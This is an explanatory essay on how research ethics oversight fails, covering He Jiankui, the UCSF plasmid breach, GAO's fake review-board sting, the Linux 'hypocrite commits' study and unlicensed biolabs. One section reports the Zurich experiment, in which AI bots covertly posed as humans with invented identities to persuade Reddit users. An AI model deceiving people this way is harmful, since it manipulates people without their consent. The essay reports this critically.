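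He Jiankui cited the report within weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* describes his ethics application of March 2017, in which he told the hospital's reviewers that the US academies had for the first time approved editing embryos to treat serious disease. He did not dwell on the report's warning that the technique was not ready to be tried in people. At a dinner in Hong Kong on November 26, 2018, hours after the news broke, Alta Charo, one of the report's authors, asked him whether he understood its principles. Cohen reports that he told her, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

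He had not complied. Sperm washing was a reasonable alternative, CCR5 does not cause a disease, and investigators later called his ethics papers forged.

Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who objects to treating He as a lone deceiver, thinks the report contributed to what happened by failing to draw a clear enough red line. Hurlbut also blames the practice of appointing a small elite group to decide how scientists should be regulated. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) makes a related objection to letting scientific academies set the agenda for the whole world. Greely lists Hurlbut himself among the academics who had hints or direct knowledge of He's work and said nothing, though Hurlbut says he discouraged He.

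Richard Hynes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also helped write the report, replies that reading it as permission for what He did strains the facts. The report set strict criteria, which He ignored, and called for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Charo asks whether anyone can really believe that He would have stopped if the committee had called for a moratorium instead.

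Hynes is right about what the report permitted, and Charo is probably right about He, who went ahead despite repeated warnings from people he admired. But a code also has to guide everyone else. A flat prohibition would have given He nothing to quote to a hospital committee, and a reader who knew of the prohibition could have seen the violation without assessing his medical reasoning. Even a member of the committee that wrote the criteria interpreted them flexibly. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* recounts that Lowthorp, one of its authors, asked at the launch whether a person with moral objections to embryo screening would count as having no reasonable alternative. Robin Lovell-Badge, the committee member, said yes.

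The criteria did help some colleagues object. Matthew Porteus had helped write the report, and his complaint that He's plan had no medical justification echoed its criteria. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that Pei Duanqing, a Chinese stem-cell scientist who also helped write the report, strongly criticised He after learning of the implanted embryos a few months before the Hong Kong summit. So at least two people who knew the criteria well used them, or something like them, to criticise He in private. Neither is known to have reported him, and a clearer prohibition would not have specified whom they should contact.

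Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, opposed an outright ban because he thought it would cast a shadow over useful science. Michigan Public reported in December 2018 that he defended an editorial calling for more specific criteria, so that researchers could not rationalise their way past them.

### Asilomar and the uncertified plasmid

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves successfully. The usual example is recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread dangerous genes. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions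 under which the work could resume. On the day the conference ended, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) revisits the meeting.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations of the voluntary pause and only two violations of the federal guidelines that followed. Even privately funded scientists mostly obeyed the guidelines. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, called the dangers imaginary and publicly objected to the rules, but when investigators interviewed the researchers in his laboratory, none said he had broken them.

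Conditions favoured compliance, though. Many of the scientists feared the hazard, and they soon realised that a breach could damage public trust in them and lead to stricter laws. The original pause lasted about seven months. Cook-Deegan thinks there would have been more violations if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically suspect. His count would also exclude any violation that stayed hidden.

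One of the two known violations stayed hidden for about half a year. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was racing several rivals to clone the rat insulin gene. To copy a gene in bacteria, the scientists first inserted it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The federal guidelines allowed only plasmids that the NIH had certified. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, heard by telephone that an NIH committee had approved a promising one called pBR322, and he started work without realising that the NIH's director still had to certify it.

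That mistake was innocent, but the team's later conduct was less so. The team learned at a meeting on February 4 that pBR322 was not certified, yet continued growing and examining the bacteria until at least March 3. The guidelines required the lead scientist to report problems in writing to the NIH and the university's biosafety committee. Instead William Rutter, one of the two laboratory heads, telephoned a deputy director of the NIH. Rutter later testified that he had deliberately conveyed the fact without creating "a need to disclose" it. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19 and repeated the cloning with a certified plasmid. In May the university announced the achievement at a press conference, where nobody mentioned the breach.

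The chairman of the biosafety committee heard rumours through a technician that month, but the committee did not get the full story and did not notify the NIH. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, exposed the breach in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that by October scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly under such strict rules. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told the Crimson that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on scientists' self-regulation.

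In 1995, a federal judge in a patent case found that the team had kept the cloned DNA after destroying the bacteria, used data from it in their *Science* article and patent application, and named the certified plasmid as the source. Rutter and his fellow laboratory head, Howard Goodman, testified that they had destroyed all of it, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman's notes of a call to the biotechnology company Genentech in March 1977 read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit appeals court reversed the finding that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. The court accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322, but held that neither the wrong name nor the breach of the guidelines would have mattered to a patent examiner.

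The breach harmed nobody, and the NIH certified pBR322 that July. But Congress was considering bills to control recombinant DNA research in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the violation might have led to a stricter law. Scientists who wanted to keep governing themselves therefore had a reason, beyond loyalty to the team, to keep the violation quiet.

### How much does a punishment deter?

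In the simplest model of deterrence, a person weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment:

expected penalty = probability × severity

Suppose a researcher values being first with a forbidden experiment at $1 million, and punishment would cost $5 million in lost salary, grants and reputation. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the researcher goes ahead. Doubling the punishment to $10 million would only make the expected penalty equal to the gain. Keeping the punishment at $5 million but raising the chance to 40 percent would make the expected penalty $2 million. At a 2 percent chance, the punishment would have to cost more than $50 million to deter the researcher, and few scientists have that much to lose. A professional society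 can't make punishment much more severe, because expulsion is usually its harshest penalty.

Before anyone is punished, somebody has to notice the work and understand it, then report it, and an institution has to act. Secrecy makes each step less likely. If the chances of these steps are 50, 20 and 50 percent, the chance of punishment is only 5 percent, and the expected penalty in the example falls to $250,000. A stricter code with harsher sanctions does not directly change any of these chances, and it may make reporting less likely if colleagues hesitate to ruin someone they know.

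Real people don't calculate like this. A very small risk of disgrace may deter a cautious scientist, while an overconfident one may ignore a large risk. He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration. He planned to announce his experiment himself, so he can't have been relying on never being found out.

The two known violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines had very different consequences. The university and the NIH both inquired into the UCSF case and took no further action. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, resigned as head of his department and lost several grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to certain funding and research proposals. Cook-Deegan considers this fair and proportionate, because Cline was probably seeking reputation and the penalties mainly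 damaged his reputation. Greely wants science to exclude He Jiankui for a long time, partly to discourage imitators. Such penalties may well deter people who expect to be identified, but they came too late to protect Cline's patients or the children in He's experiment.

### What defenders of codes answer

Few defenders claim that a code can stop a determined person. Hynes concedes that self-regulation failed in He's case but still wants it to supplement government regulation. Emerson Murphy-Hill, whose team found no effect from the ACM code, still called it admirable for the society to keep its code up to date, according to NC State (2018). Earlier research his team reviewed credits codes with more modest benefits, such as helping people think about a problem before it arises and giving employees a reason to refuse unethical work.

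The best argument for professional codes is that their successes are hard to see. A scandal leaves a record, but an experiment that a scientist decides not to attempt usually doesn't, so a collection of scandals makes codes look less effective than they are. Cook-Deegan writes that many conceivable experiments on people could yield interesting data but researchers don't do them, and he credits norms that two generations of scientists have come to take for granted. Federal regulations and review boards also support those norms, however, so codes don't deserve all the credit.

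Cook-Deegan also says that research moratoria generally work well but that isolated individuals may violate them. General compliance is a large achievement for most risks, but it is less reassuring when a single hidden experiment can do the harm, as it could with an edited embryo.

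## What can an ethics review board detect?

A review board works mainly from documents. Researchers send it a protocol (a detailed plan of the study), the consent form for participants, and often their own credentials, such as a CV or a medical licence. Under the US federal rules that Kutz summarises, a board may approve a study only if the plan minimises the risks to participants and the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge. Researchers must also seek informed consent and protect participants' privacy. A board has at least five members, including a scientist and a nonscientist, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in a review.

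Board members can tell from a careful reading whether a plan is dangerous or a consent form is misleading. They can't tell whether the researcher will follow the plan, whether the earlier tests it mentions took place, or whether it omits something important.

The researcher's description of a study also affects how closely anyone reviews it. According to GAO's 2023 report, a majority of the board must meet to discuss a study that poses more than minimal risk, while a single experienced member may approve certain safer ones. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt from review. Under federal guidance, investigators should not decide whether their own work is exempt, but whoever does decide will usually have to rely on the investigator's description.

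After approval, the board must review riskier studies at least once a year, and between reviews it relies largely on investigators to report problems. Kutz describes a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in which a 47-year-old man died in 2002 after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence. The FDA later found that the board had not supervised the trial adequately.

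### GAO's undercover test

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested how much of this paperwork anyone verified. They invented a review board, a medical device company and a device. The board and the company had made-up officials and a mailbox for an address. The investigators say they dealt with everyone online or by fax.

The investigators set up a website for the board and advertised the board online and in newspapers with the promise of "Fast Approval!" Six real companies responded. Five only made inquiries, but one sent the protocol for a privately funded trial of invasive surgery that was already under way, and asked the board to approve one of its clinics as a new site. The investigators had no medical expertise, yet they could have approved the site without registering with any federal agency. They turned the company down and destroyed its documents. The company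 may have acted in good faith, but a dishonest sponsor could set up a board like this to approve its own research.

The invented company then applied to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for the written assurance that institutions need before they can receive federal research money. It named the invented board as its reviewer. HHS received an online form and a faxed signature, approved the application and listed the company in a public directory.

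The law required HHS to consider whether the named board was adequate. The director of its Office for Human Research Protections said this would take more staff. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or nearly ten filings each per working day. Officials said they did not check whether the information was true and would not think it worthwhile even with more resources, because they expected to catch liars at the grant application stage. But an assurance can also be used outside grant applications. The investigators put their assurance number on the company's website, and representatives of a real board that later rejected the device said the number had made the company look credible.

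The device was an implant to help women heal after surgery. It matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices, which normally need the agency's permission before a trial. The investigators wrote the protocol from material they found online, left parts of it vague and claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. They sent all this to three real independent boards, meaning ones outside any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. They chose boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

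Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the trial. It asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and once it had the form, all seven members voted in favour. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe" and accepted the false FDA clearance as a reason to skip a risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. Coast also never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

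The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and its manager worried that the device could cause infection or sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. One of its members later called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. Two of them still stopped a dangerous plan, without discovering that the company did not exist. To satisfy them, the investigators would have had to invent animal data and surgical records, which they decided they lacked the expertise to do. A dishonest surgeon would find this easier. Because one approval was enough, a real company could have started the trial with Coast's permission, regardless of the other boards. Three boards are too few to show how often this would happen.

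Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that GAO had defrauded his company. According to the company's press release, which Applied Clinical Trials published, when Coast asked for proof that the lead researcher was licensed, it received a forged Virginia licence. Dueber uncovered the deception about four months after the approval, when a congressional committee asked Coast for documents. He said that Coast had since changed its procedures to verify more, but that it had lost more than $100,000 and at least five jobs because of the affair. The release also complained about a fake assurance number, but according to GAO, HHS had issued a real number to the fake company.

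Dueber had a point, since a board that treated every applicant as a possible forger would be slow and expensive. But the forgeries don't explain why Coast approved an implant without seeing evidence that it was safe. The FDA found that Coast had failed to determine whether the risks were reasonable and had approved a consent form that lacked basic elements (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. Several large customers then left and the company closed, potentially affecting about 300 studies.

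### Federal oversight since the test

Since July 2009, boards that review research on FDA-regulated products have had to register with HHS, and a formal rule now also requires boards that review HHS-supported research to register. Registration gives inspectors a list of boards, but GAO had no difficulty registering a board it had invented, so the requirement would not have exposed it. A board that reviews only privately funded surgery still does not have to register.

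The Office for Human Research Protections also added disclaimers to its website that a registration or an assurance does not mean the office has evaluated a board's competence. The disclaimers may make a fake company less credible to a careful reader, but they do not make one harder to create.

GAO's 2023 report found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how well board reviews protect people. Independent boards, the kind GAO had tested, reviewed 48 percent of the research on investigational drugs in GAO's data in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Yet the FDA found that they made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection.

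The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, according to GAO. That would require about three times as many inspections as the agency currently carries out. GAO also recommended that the Office for Human Research Protections assess each year whether it inspects enough boards. As of December 2025, the office still had not carried out that recommendation, and HHS said staff cuts would slow the work.

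GAO had also suggested ways to measure whether boards are effective, including mock protocols, which would make its undercover test a routine exercise. The agencies met with experts to discuss the options, and GAO counted the recommendation as implemented although HHS had not adopted any new approach. Inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, so a board could pass an inspection and still believe a false application.

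### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A board that learns what a study really involves may still be unable to stop it. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in a real online debate. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written comments from 34 accounts without telling users that they were debating a machine or taking part in a study.

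Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the design and analyse an archive of the comments that the forum's moderators released. The experiment compared three kinds of comment:

- Generic comments took no account of who the user was.
- Personalised comments drew on guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which other AI models had made from the user's posting history.
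- "Community aligned" comments came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o model that the team had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, an AI judge ranked them in a tournament, and the winner appeared after a random delay.

The archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. It covers 33 accounts, one fewer than the team used, so it may be incomplete. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43 percent of the comments. The characters it invented included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

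The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, about seven months before it began. The researchers presented it as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and according to Swissinfo it was the only one to involve AI bots. A university spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

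The researchers did not tell the moderators until March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. One argument for that secrecy is that people who know they are debating a bot may respond differently, and the committee's advice to inform participants "as much as possible" did not rule it out. But Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025) that research participants provide a service and must be told about any risks, even low ones. The committee's advice about the platform's rules was less flexible, and Horizons reports that the experiment violated Reddit's guidelines.

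A university spokesperson told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that the committee's assessments were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. It is therefore unclear what approval meant in this case, although Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) says that the university stood by its approval.

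The moderators told users about the experiment on April 26, 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct deeply wrong, both morally and legally. It also began making formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

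Reddit could ban the accounts, and its chief legal officer said it had detected many of them. It did not know that they belonged to a university study. The committee knew of the plan for months and does not appear to have warned Reddit. Jaidka and Ahmed still think the comments are valuable evidence of how AI tries to persuade people outside a laboratory. Their own analysis was exempt from board review because it covered only public posts written by machines.

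### The Minnesota study of the Linux kernel

Some boards conclude that a study falls outside their remit. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used anonymous Gmail addresses to send four small changes, or patches, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Three of the patches looked like minor repairs but would also have introduced new bugs. Wu and Lu called such patches "hypocrite commits" and wanted to show that an attacker could use them to get security flaws past the people who review open-source software.

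The developers did not know they were part of an experiment. According to IEEE S&P (2021), a statement by the programme committee of a leading computer security conference, they accepted none of the three faulty patches, though not necessarily because they had spotted the bugs.

That conference had accepted the researchers' paper before anyone consulted the university's review board. When the researchers announced the paper on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories wrote to the conference, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that they saw no indication of board approval. They quoted a reply in which the research team described the work as regular bug-patching. The conference's chairs then told the researchers to ask their board. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside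 its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

The ruling was defensible because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, and one can describe the study as a test of how a software project screens code. But the people who screened the code may see the study differently. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, complained in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) that he had been "researched on" and learned of it only afterwards. The conference's programme committee debated at length whether the developers had been human subjects, without reaching agreement.

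The board may also have lacked the facts it needed. In April 2021, the same research group sent the kernel developers more patches as part of an unrelated project, and the resulting dispute led the developers to ban the whole university from contributing. The programme committee then reopened the case, examined the board's documents and concluded that the researchers had not given the board enough detail about the experiment. It also criticised them for deceiving the developers, for not explaining the study to them afterwards and for risking bugs in critical software. It thought a simulated project would have produced results at least as useful with much less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction.

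Michael Oakes, the University of Minnesota's incoming head of research, had led review boards for 20 years and did not want them to take on computer science experiments. He agreed that the researchers should have asked the Linux developers for permission, but told Times Higher Education that oversight belonged in the university department. The department had not been much of a safeguard in this case. Its leaders said in their *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that they had learned the details of the research only on April 21, the day they issued the statement and about five months after the objections on Twitter.

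The conference changed its rules so that, from 2022, an ethics committee would review any paper that its authors or reviewers had flagged as raising significant ethical concerns, even if a review board had approved the work. The committee could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. The rule covers studies that no board has seen, but only if the researchers submit them to the conference, and usually after the experiment is over.

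### Boards that are never asked, deceived or powerless

An ethics review board cannot detect problems in a study that nobody submits to it, however carefully it reads or however strict its standards are. The Minnesota board could not have prevented the Linux experiment in August 2020, because it first heard of the study months later. Someone else, such as a funder, an employer or a hospital whose cooperation the researcher needs, has to insist on a review before the work begins. Researchers who pay for their own work, or move a trial abroad, may be able to avoid any such requirement.

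A board that is being deceived still has an application to check, and some checks take minutes. Coast could have searched the FDA's database and asked Virginia's licensing authority about the lead researcher. Other institutions can also check a board's paperwork. A call to the hospital named on He Jiankui's disputed approval form might have revealed a problem before any embryo transfer. Boards can also make lying harder by asking detailed questions, as the two that rejected GAO's device did. Neither method works against an applicant with genuine credentials who describes one study but intends to carry out another.

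A board may also understand a study well but lack the power or jurisdiction to stop it. With binding authority, the Zurich committee could have enforced its advice, and a broader definition of human subjects might have brought the Linux study under the Minnesota board. But stronger powers could encourage concealment, because a researcher who expects a binding refusal has more reason to leave out the awkward part of a plan or not to apply at all. The Zurich researchers may have been more willing to show their plan to the committee because the committee could not stop them.

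## What happens when private money or another country puts work beyond the rules?

Many safeguards depend on who pays for research or where it takes place. Researchers can avoid some of them without deceiving a review board, either by using money that carries no conditions or by working in a country where the rules are weaker or nobody is checking. If investigators were right that He Jiankui paid for his experiment himself, he used money that carried no conditions.

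### Patients treated abroad

In July 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) became the first scientist known to have tried genetic engineering on people. He treated two women with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Italy and one in Israel. He exposed some of each patient's bone marrow cells to plasmids carrying a haemoglobin gene, then gave the cells back. Neither woman benefited, and Cline did not fully report the results, according to the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy*.

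Cline was still waiting for approval when he operated, and his experiment went against NIH guidelines. It became public about three months later, in October, when the Los Angeles Times reported it. UCLA then asked him to step down temporarily as chief of its haematology and oncology division while it investigated, as The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) recorded.

Cline avoided the review by going abroad, but he was punished anyway. He still worked for an American university and depended on federal grants, so the NIH could penalise him for what he had done in two other countries. The NIH also warned other researchers not to attempt similar experiments, according to Labroots (2022), a science news site. A scientist with private funding and no university post would have had less to lose.

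William Halford held a post at Southern Illinois University, but he ran his best-known trial through a company. Halford, who was not a medical doctor, had made a herpes vaccine from a live, weakened virus. He injected people with it in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013 and on the Caribbean island of St Kitts in 2016. Neither the FDA nor a review board oversaw the injections, according to KFF Health News' *FDA launches criminal investigation into unauthorized herpes vaccine research*.

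The St Kitts trial ran from March to August 2016. IFLScience's *Shady herpes vaccine trial by rogue scientist could cost university millions* reported that the consent forms said the trial was ignoring FDA regulations. If the university's account is true, the participants knew that the trial lacked oversight before the university, Halford's employer, did.

The trial came to light because the company wanted publicity. In October 2016 Halford's firm, Rational Vaccines, issued a press release about 17 patients, claiming a "stunning reduction in herpes symptoms", Caribbean News Service later reported. SIU says it first learned of the trial that month. A spokeswoman said Halford had not needed the university's review board because the university did not oversee the trial. SIU began to review its procedures only after a reporter asked about the lack of a review board, according to KFF Health News,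 which also publicised the hotel-room injections.

Halford died of cancer in June 2017. KFF Health News' *University Under Fire For Off-The-Grid Herpes Vaccine Experiments* reports that SIU's ethics panel opened a full investigation that December and that the medical school halted all its herpes research. The university later admitted that Halford had broken its rules and the law, but denied having known what he was doing. KFF Health News reported in April 2018 that the FDA had begun a criminal investigation, but the agency told CNN (2018) that it could neither confirm nor deny one. The FDA rarely prosecutes research violations. It usually imposes administrative sanctions, such as barring the researcher from future trials, but these could not be applied to Halford after his death.

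The rules in St Kitts may not have been weak. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Investigation*, the country's chief medical officer said that Rational Vaccines had not obtained approval from local officials, and the government opened its own investigation. SIU told the US health department that it had understood that the company was responsible for getting any necessary government approval.

The university treated the trial as Rational Vaccines' business, but it had a patent agreement with the company and so had an interest in the vaccine. Kayte Spector-Bagdady, a bioethicist who was not involved in the research, read the university's letter to the health department and thought the university probably could not be held liable unless officials had approved of Halford's conduct or seriously failed in their oversight. A university in that position has little legal incentive to ask what its professors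 do through their own companies.

### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer named Jesalyn Harper noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in a warehouse wall in Reedley, California. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory. The city obtained a warrant and found blood and tissue samples, biological agents and about 1,000 mice. Some containers were labeled with the names of pathogens, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and others had no label or a code that nobody deciphered. Workers said the mice had been genetically engineered to catch and carry the virus that causes COVID-19. These details come from the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which took up the case because the man behind the laboratory, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese national.

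City officials then had trouble finding an agency to take charge. According to the committee, the FBI declined to investigate and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) refused to speak to the officials. California Insider's *Outrage Grows Over CDC Inaction on Chinese Biolab in California*, a highly critical account, reports that no single authority could deal with all the pathogens, chemicals and other hazards. It adds that the CDC responded only after the city asked its congressman, Jim Costa, to intervene.

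Part of the difficulty was legal, because the Federal Select Agent Program covers only certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who holds them must register, whoever pays for the work. Ebola virus is on the program's list, but HIV and the organisms that cause malaria and tuberculosis are not. One freezer in Reedley was labelled "Ebola", though the label does not prove that it contained the virus. The CDC failed to find the freezer, and local officials had to handle its destruction, according to *US representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report*, from the Office of Rep. Jim Costa.

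Reedley and its county spent $350,000 disposing of the laboratory's contents. According to an article on the website of Rep. Jim Costa's office, they had no federal grant for this and relied on a decades-old city ordinance that let the city pursue the property for the money. They also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials, which eventually led to Zhu's arrest in October 2023.

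Prosecutors succeeded by using laws about selling products. In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, including wire fraud, distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and making a false statement to the FDA. He had fraudulently sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million (KTNV, *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*). Sentencing has since been delayed, giving the defence time to seek a new trial (Colón, 2026, *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed*).

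It is still unclear how much research, if any, went on in Reedley. Federal officials said after the verdict that the investigation had found no public health threat from the stored materials, according to The Business Journal's *Federal jury convicts Reedley biolab figure in COVID test fraud scheme*. That finding makes the more alarming accounts less plausible, but it comes partly from agencies that local officials had accused of ignoring them. Prosecutors also said Zhu had tried to move the business to Reedley under a new name after an inspection elsewhere. Inspectors had seen the operation before, yet it still reappeared at an address where nobody expected a laboratory.

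In early 2026, more than two years after Zhu's arrest, police and the FBI raided a suspected laboratory in a Las Vegas house owned by a company connected to him. Several people had already fallen severely ill, according to Capitol Releases. In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) argues that the two cases expose major gaps in oversight. Costa and two senators, one from each party, have introduced bills to help federal agencies identify unlawful laboratories. The Senate bill would create a federal log of transfers of high-risk agents and require periodic evaluations of high-containment laboratories, according to congress.wiki (2026), which lists no progress since the bill was introduced in March.

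A log would help officials trace material that moves between law-abiding laboratories, but it would have led them to the Reedley warehouse only if a supplier had recorded a delivery there.

### US policy on dangerous biology without federal money

The United States has no general system for reviewing dangerous biological research that is privately funded. Federal policies before 2025 did not cover it, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, was meant to change this. It gave officials 180 days, until early November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research conducted without federal funds. If they lacked the legal authority, they were to propose legislation to the president by the same deadline.

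The order also set a 120-day deadline for new rules on federally funded work. Officials missed it by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The U.S. government finally published the rules on July 20, 2026, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would need a new statute. For privately funded research, the policy promises only that a working group will explore further measures. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the matter in those terms on November 17, a year after the deadline for a strategy. Officials may have sent the president a proposal privately, but they do not seem to have published one.

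For now, the treatment of privately funded work depends on whether the institution also takes federal money for life sciences:

| Institution | Its duties for privately funded work |
|---|---|
| Receives federal life-science money | Identify dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and report it to its main federal funder each year |
| Receives none | None under the policy, which "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

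An institution without federal funds that ignores this encouragement may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later.

The ban on federal funding does not itself prohibit the privately funded projects that a university reports, and outsiders may never hear of them. The executive order had called for a public source of information about reported research, including privately funded work where the law allowed. But under the policy, institutions report to their funding agency, which treats the information as proprietary business information where appropriate.

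A scientist might also move a project from the university to a separate company that takes no federal money, much as Halford ran his trial through Rational Vaccines. The policy counts companies and sole proprietorships as research institutions, but it imposes duties only on institutions that receive or seek federal funds.

Rules on synthetic DNA have the same limit. Laboratories can order custom DNA from a supplier or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA and machines only from certified suppliers, which must check customers' identities and screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit organisation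 that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes the policy's penalties and independent testing but points out that private laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt.

A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Such a law would be especially useful against secret research because the supplier would run the check whether or not the customer had told anyone else about the project.

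### Companies that want to edit embryos

American restrictions on embryo editing also work through public money, though less directly. Congress has for years barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so private donors and companies pay for much of it. Since 2015, Congress has also included a condition in the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering any application for a trial using embryos with heritable genetic changes. Such a trial cannot lawfully start without the FDA's permission, so the condition effectively bans these trials. It does not stop a private laboratory from editing embryos it will never use for a pregnancy.

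In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a company in San Francisco, had been working quietly towards the birth of a gene-edited baby. Its backers included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company had announced $30 million in funding shortly before the article appeared. According to the newspaper, it had been looking for a country that would allow the work, and the United Arab Emirates was one possibility. Preventive denied that it was rushing towards a birth. It said it planned to do preclinical research, meaning laboratory work before any trial in people, and to publish the results.

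The newspaper's account and Preventive's plan are compatible, because a company can do years of honest laboratory work while asking where it might eventually run a trial. Looking for a permissive country is lawful, and a company that found one could follow all of that country's rules. Publication would let other scientists judge whether the editing was safe, but it would not oblige Preventive to wait for their agreement. Preventive would also decide when to publish. He Jiankui had planned a journal paper too, to appear after the births.

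Origin Genomics, another company in the field, took a more open approach in 2026, which gives critics a chance to object before anyone is pregnant. He Jiankui's critics had no such chance because he worked in secret. But even a company that wants federal supervision of a trial cannot have it as long as Congress forbids the FDA to consider an application.

### Do bans drive the work into private hands?

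Opponents of bans argue that people determined to do the research will do it anyway, with private money or in another country, where they face less scrutiny. On this view, a government that refuses to fund or review a project gives up its best chance of influencing it. Embryo editing is the clearest example. The FDA cannot consider applications, so it cannot demand animal data, require long-term monitoring of the children, or refuse permission and give its reasons. A company with a serious plan therefore has a reason to go elsewhere.

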